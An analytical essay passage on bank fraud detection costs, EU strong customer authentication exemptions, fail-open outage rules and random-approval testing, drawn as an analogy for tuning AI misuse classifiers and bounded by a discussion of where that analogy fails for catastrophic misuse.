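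Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues built a detector that picks the cheaper action for each payment (*Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk*). On real transactions from a large European card processor, it improved on leading algorithms by up to 23%, measured by cost. The 23% figure is the best of several comparisons, so a bank should probably expect a smaller improvement.

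The method needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with Calibrated Probabilities* (Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and Aouada, 2014) therefore compares two ways of calibrating the scores to find the model with the lowest real losses. Calibration matters a lot here because engineers often discard most of the legitimate payments before training so that fraud makes up enough of the data. The scores are then far too high for real traffic, like those of a guard model tested on a set in which half the examples are harmful.

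A later paper on the same approach, *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015), gives the costs in detail. It used 236,735 card transactions, each with 27 attributes, including a label for fraud. A miss costs the amount of the payment. Every alert costs the same administrative sum, whether or not it is correct, because someone has to investigate it. Flagging a payment is then worthwhile when

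chance of fraud > cost of an investigation / amount of the payment.

This list of costs omits the harm done by stopping a legitimate payment. The shopper may lose a hotel room or switch to another card, and the bank loses the fee on the sale. If this harm is c, on top of the cost of the investigation, the threshold becomes (investigation + c) / (amount + c). The next table assumes that an investigation costs €10 and, in the last column, that c is €20.

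| Payment | Threshold, investigation only | Threshold, customer included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €20 | 50% | 75% |
| €100 | 10% | 25% |
| €1,000 | 1% | 2.9% |

For larger payments, ignoring the harm that false alarms do to customers makes the system two to three times too strict. A study that leaves out this harm can therefore report savings that partly come from shifting harm from the bank to its customers. Researchers can tell from the transaction how much money a missed fraud loses, but they have to guess much of the harm from a false alarm.

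Newer work also weighs errors by the money involved. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) applies costs that vary by transaction to bank transfers, where a single payment can be much larger than a card purchase. *Value Detection Rate* (Dervovic, Amiri and Cashmore, 2023) describes a measure that, unlike the usual academic ones, compares fraud detectors by the money they save, and which the industry uses. For example, a detector that catches nine €10 frauds and misses one of €1,000 has 90% recall but stops only 8% of the losses.

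### The EU's default identity check

European law by default requires an extra check, called strong customer authentication, for electronic payments. The customer must provide at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a registered phone. A bank or payment company can skip the check only under listed exemptions, such as those for small contactless payments, road tolls, repeated payments and payees the customer has marked as trusted.

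The exemption most like a safety classifier is transaction risk analysis. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a provider may skip the check on a remote payment, such as an online purchase, when three conditions hold:

1. The provider's own fraud rate for that type of payment is at or below a set limit.
2. The amount is no higher than the ceiling that goes with that limit.
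3. A real-time analysis has found no warning signs, such as unusual spending, malware, an abnormal location or a known fraud pattern.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the limits.

| Payments up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

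A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can skip the check on a €200 purchase but not on one of €300. Above €500, no provider can use this exemption, however low its fraud rate. A provider therefore needs a low fraud rate to fail open, and an even lower one to fail open on larger amounts. A provider that skips the check is also liable for the loss if the payment turns out to be unauthorised.

*Calculation of fraud rates*, an article of the same regulation, defines the rate as the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments, whether checked or exempted. A provider can therefore have much more fraud on its exempted payments than the limit suggests. If half of its card payments by value go through the check and have a fraud rate of 0.05%, the other half can reach 0.21% before the overall rate exceeds 0.13%.

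Two companies usually handle a card payment, one for the shop and one for the cardholder. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which wrote the technical standards, has confirmed that only the company that wants to skip the check has to be under the limit.

The fraud-rate limits don't measure false alarms, so a provider can lower its fraud rate and qualify for the exemption either by detecting fraud better or by declining more honest customers. Competition probably discourages the second approach, since people stop using cards that are often declined.

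### Fraud with and without the check

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, gives the latest European figures, which are for 2024. Reported fraud rose 17% in a year to €4.2 billion, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Cards accounted for €1.3 billion of it, with a fraud rate of 0.033%.

Within the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries), card payments without the check had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the shop's payment company was outside the area, where the check may not be mandatory, the rate without the check was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

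These ratios don't measure how much fraud the check prevents, because the two groups contain different kinds of payments. Most unchecked card payments in shops are contactless, and small contactless payments had a fraud rate that rounds to 0.00%. Online and other remote card payments had a rate of 0.091%, 13 times the rate for in-person ones. Suppose that half of the unchecked payments by value are contactless payments in shops with a 0.01% fraud rate and half are online purchases with a 0.15% rate, while all the checked payments are online purchases with a 0.05% rate. The unchecked group's overall fraud rate is then 1.6 times the checked group's, although the rate for its online purchases is three times as high.

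Checked bank transfers had a higher fraud rate than unchecked ones, but the EBA and ECB don't conclude that the check is useless. The comparison is misleading because banks tend to apply the check to larger or riskier transfers, while many exempt transfers go between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems, where fraudsters have little to gain. The same problem can make a stronger safeguard look worse than no safeguard when any safety classifier sends it the hardest cases. A fair test would take payments with the same risk score and check a random half of them.

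Remote card payments that providers let through under the risk-analysis exemption had a fraud rate of 0.09% in the first half of 2024 and 0.08% in the second, about the same as remote card payments overall. Payments exempted just for being small had slightly higher rates, 0.10% and 0.11%, which is modest evidence that providers are reasonably good at choosing which payments to let through unchecked. But exempted payments aren't especially safe, and the EBA and ECB suspect that fraudsters aim for payments likely to fall under common exemptions.

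Although the check is the legal default, only 40% of electronic card payments went through it in 2024. Those payments made up about 64% of the total value. The exemptions remove the check from many small payments but leave it on many large ones.

Deciding by average losses would exempt even more payments from the check, but that leaves out the check's deterrent effect. At a fraud rate of 0.091%, a €100 remote payment has an expected loss of about nine cents, which hardly justifies interrupting the customer. That rate is low partly because fraudsters know they may be checked, so it would soon rise if every bank dropped the check. An AI operator that sees little misuse behind a strict classifier should likewise be careful about concluding that the classifier can be relaxed.

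### Customers who pass the check and still lose their money

An identity check can't help much when a fraudster persuades the real customer to pay, because the real customer passes the check. This kind of manipulation accounted for 74% of credit transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. Trusted access to AI models has a similar gap.

Customers bore about 85% of the losses on credit transfers, compared with 38% on cards. A bank that passes most of the loss to its customers has less reason to stop a suspicious transfer, so the incentive that makes cost-based fraud control work on cards is much weaker for transfers. The EBA and ECB suggest that some countries may be treating every payment that passed the check as authorised by the customer.

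The EU's new Payment Services Regulation will soon require a bank to refund a consumer who was tricked by someone posing as that bank, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The bank will have 15 business days to pay or explain a refusal, and can refuse if it has good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. The refund right doesn't cover scams in which the caller poses as a relative or a police officer.

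The regulation also introduces a default delay. When a customer raises their spending limit by app or phone, the higher limit will take effect only after four hours unless they have changed that setting earlier. This gives someone under pressure from a fraudster time to realise what is happening, and barely inconveniences an honest customer who is in no hurry. Delay is an underused option between failing open and failing closed, though it won't help against an attacker who is willing to wait.

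Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, write that the agreed text keeps the core requirement for an identity check and clarifies the exemptions, including risk analysis. The text is not yet in force. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that governments adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026. A committee of the European Parliament approved it on December 1, and the full Parliament is due to vote on December 14. The rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force.

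For payments the customer didn't authorise, European law's default in uncertain cases is to refund first. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026), a woman selling something online had followed a fraudulent link and entered her bank login on a fake site, and a thief took about €700. Her bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. The court ruled in October that the bank must refund such payments by the end of the next business day unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. Refunding first works because a refund, like a payment, can be reversed, and the bank can try to recover the money later if it can prove gross negligence.

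### When the bank doesn't answer

When a bank's systems are down or too slow to respond to a card payment, the card network decides whether to approve it, using rules the bank agreed to in advance. This is called stand-in processing. The rules might allow supermarket purchases of up to €100, limit each card to a few such approvals a day, and decline all purchases from jewellers. Once the bank's systems are back, the network reports what it approved.

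Some card payments go through offline, for example on a plane. A chip card can track the number and total value of its offline payments since it last connected to the bank. When either reaches a limit, the card has to go online, and the payment fails if it can't. If a card allows five offline payments of up to €50 each, a thief who steals it can spend at most €250 offline.

Both arrangements fail open with a capped loss. Another invented example shows why banks accept them. Suppose a bank is down for an hour in which customers make 100,000 payments averaging €40. At a fraud rate of 0.03%, approving all €4 million would let through €1,200 of fraud. If each failed payment does €2 of harm, declining them all would do €200,000 of harm.

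The cap matters when criminals learn about the outage. If the rules allow up to €100 per card, a gang needs almost 2,000 stolen cards before failing open costs more than failing closed. With no cap, a few dozen cards with high credit limits might be enough. But a cap per card doesn't limit the total loss, so a bank should also cap the total the network may approve on its behalf and tighten the rules as approvals approach that amount.

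Setting these rules in advance also avoids hurried decisions during an outage. The version of Microsoft's Azure filter that let text through when it was down had no such limit, so a user could send as many unfiltered requests as the service would accept until the filter came back. An AI operator could copy the banks by allowing each account a small number of unchecked requests during an outage and sending the rest to a weaker model.

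### The outcome nobody sees

A bank usually learns that it has approved a fraudulent payment because the cardholder notices and complains. When it declines a legitimate payment, there is no theft to report. The customer may call, but only some do, just as only some social media users appeal. A very strict bank can therefore have excellent fraud figures without knowing how many honest customers it has turned away.

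The missing outcomes of declined payments also affect the next classifier. If engineers train it only on approved payments, it learns nothing about the payments the old one declined. If they label every declined payment as fraud, it learns to repeat the old one's mistakes. A bank that wrongly declines most purchases from a small foreign airline will get little evidence that those purchases are legitimate.

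One solution is to approve a small random share of the payments the system would otherwise decline. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a month and its classifier would decline 10,000 of them. The bank approves a random 2% of these, or 200, and waits to see which ones turn out to be fraudulent.

| Risk score | Would be declined | Approved at random | Turned out to be fraud | Estimated legitimate payments declined |
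| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | 6,000 | 120 | 12 (10%) | 5,400 |
| Higher | 4,000 | 80 | 48 (60%) | 1,600 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 7,000 |

The bank now knows that about 70% of its declines are false alarms, though with a sample of 200, the true share is probably between 64% and 76%. It can also estimate recall for the first time, because before the experiment it knew only about frauds among the payments the classifier passed. If 500 of those turned up, the total is about 3,500, and the classifier catches 3,000 of them, or 86%.

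If the average payment is €150, the 60 frauds cost €9,000. Letting 140 honest customers through saves €20 each, or €2,800, so the test costs a net €6,200. It shows the bank that it may be too strict on the lower scores. Declining all 6,000 of those payments does €108,000 of harm to legitimate customers each month, while approving them would lead to €90,000 of fraud. Approving them would therefore save €18,000 a month, which would quickly pay for the test. However, the sample of 120 is too small to be sure. The true fraud rate in that group could be 6% or 16%, and approving the payments is better only below about 12%. The bank should keep sampling, or send this group to an identity check, before it changes the rule.

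A bank can sample small and large payments at different rates. For example, it could approve 5% of the small payments it would otherwise decline and only 0.5% of the large ones, then count each small one 20 times and each large one 200 times in its estimates. This makes the test cheaper but leaves more uncertainty about large payments. At any rate, the bank has to choose the payments at random. If staff pick the ones that look legitimate, the sample will understate fraud among declined payments.

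It can also take weeks to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, because some cardholders don't check their statements sooner. A few never notice a small fraud, and others dispute purchases they really made. An identity check is faster but less conclusive, since a person who abandons it may be a thief or a cardholder who left their phone in another room.

### How many declines are mistakes?

There is little good independent evidence on how often banks decline legitimate payments. Most industry figures come from card networks and companies that sell fraud detection, which benefit when the problem looks large. Many are based on surveys that ask shoppers whether a bank has ever declined a legitimate payment. These surveys can show that the experience is common, but not what share of declines were wrong.

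The EBA and ECB's report breaks fraud down by payment type, exemption, country and who bore the loss, but has no corresponding breakdown of legitimate payments that banks stopped. The fraud limits for the risk-analysis exemption don't take these blocked payments into account either. Regulators can therefore use these figures to judge whether the European system lets through too much fraud, but not whether it blocks too many legitimate payments.

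The lack of published tests is surprising, because false alarms cost banks money and they can afford to approve some declined payments at random. Banks may well run such tests privately, but they have little reason to publish the results, which would help criminals avoid detection and show customers how often the bank is wrong. A regulator could ask each large bank to approve a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise decline and report only the share that were legitimate. This would cost little, and providers could no longer use a low fraud rate to hide a high decline rate.

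### Where the comparison with catastrophic misuse breaks down

Fraud control is a good model for AI misuse that is frequent and limited in harm, such as spam or small scams run through a chatbot, but a poor one for help with a biological weapon.

A bank knows the most it can lose on a payment, and its total loss is the sum of the losses on each payment. The harm from an answer about a pathogen has no such maximum, and limiting the number of unchecked answers gives little protection if one is enough to cause that harm. The answer also can't be taken back, whereas the Polish customer's bank could restore her €700 within a day and reclaim it if it turned out to be wrong about her.

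Banks also learn from thousands of frauds a month, which is enough to distinguish a fraud rate of 0.08% from one of 0.11% in the European figures. An AI company may never see a catastrophe, and having seen none so far is very weak evidence that its miss rate for such requests is acceptable. The EU lets payment providers relax a safeguard once their record is good enough, but the same rule would let an AI company relax one because it had been lucky.

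Random approval fails for the same reason. A bank can lose €9,000 to find out how strict its fraud system is, but no operator should answer a random 2% of blocked requests for weapon designs. Unlike a bank, the operator can have experts label a random sample of blocked requests without answering any of them, because the text of each request still exists. The experts could count the requests that were harmless on their face, such as school biology questions, but often couldn't tell whether someone asking a dual-use question meant harm. For those requests, the operator has to estimate its false alarms from what it can learn about the users, for example by inviting a random sample of them to verify who they are.
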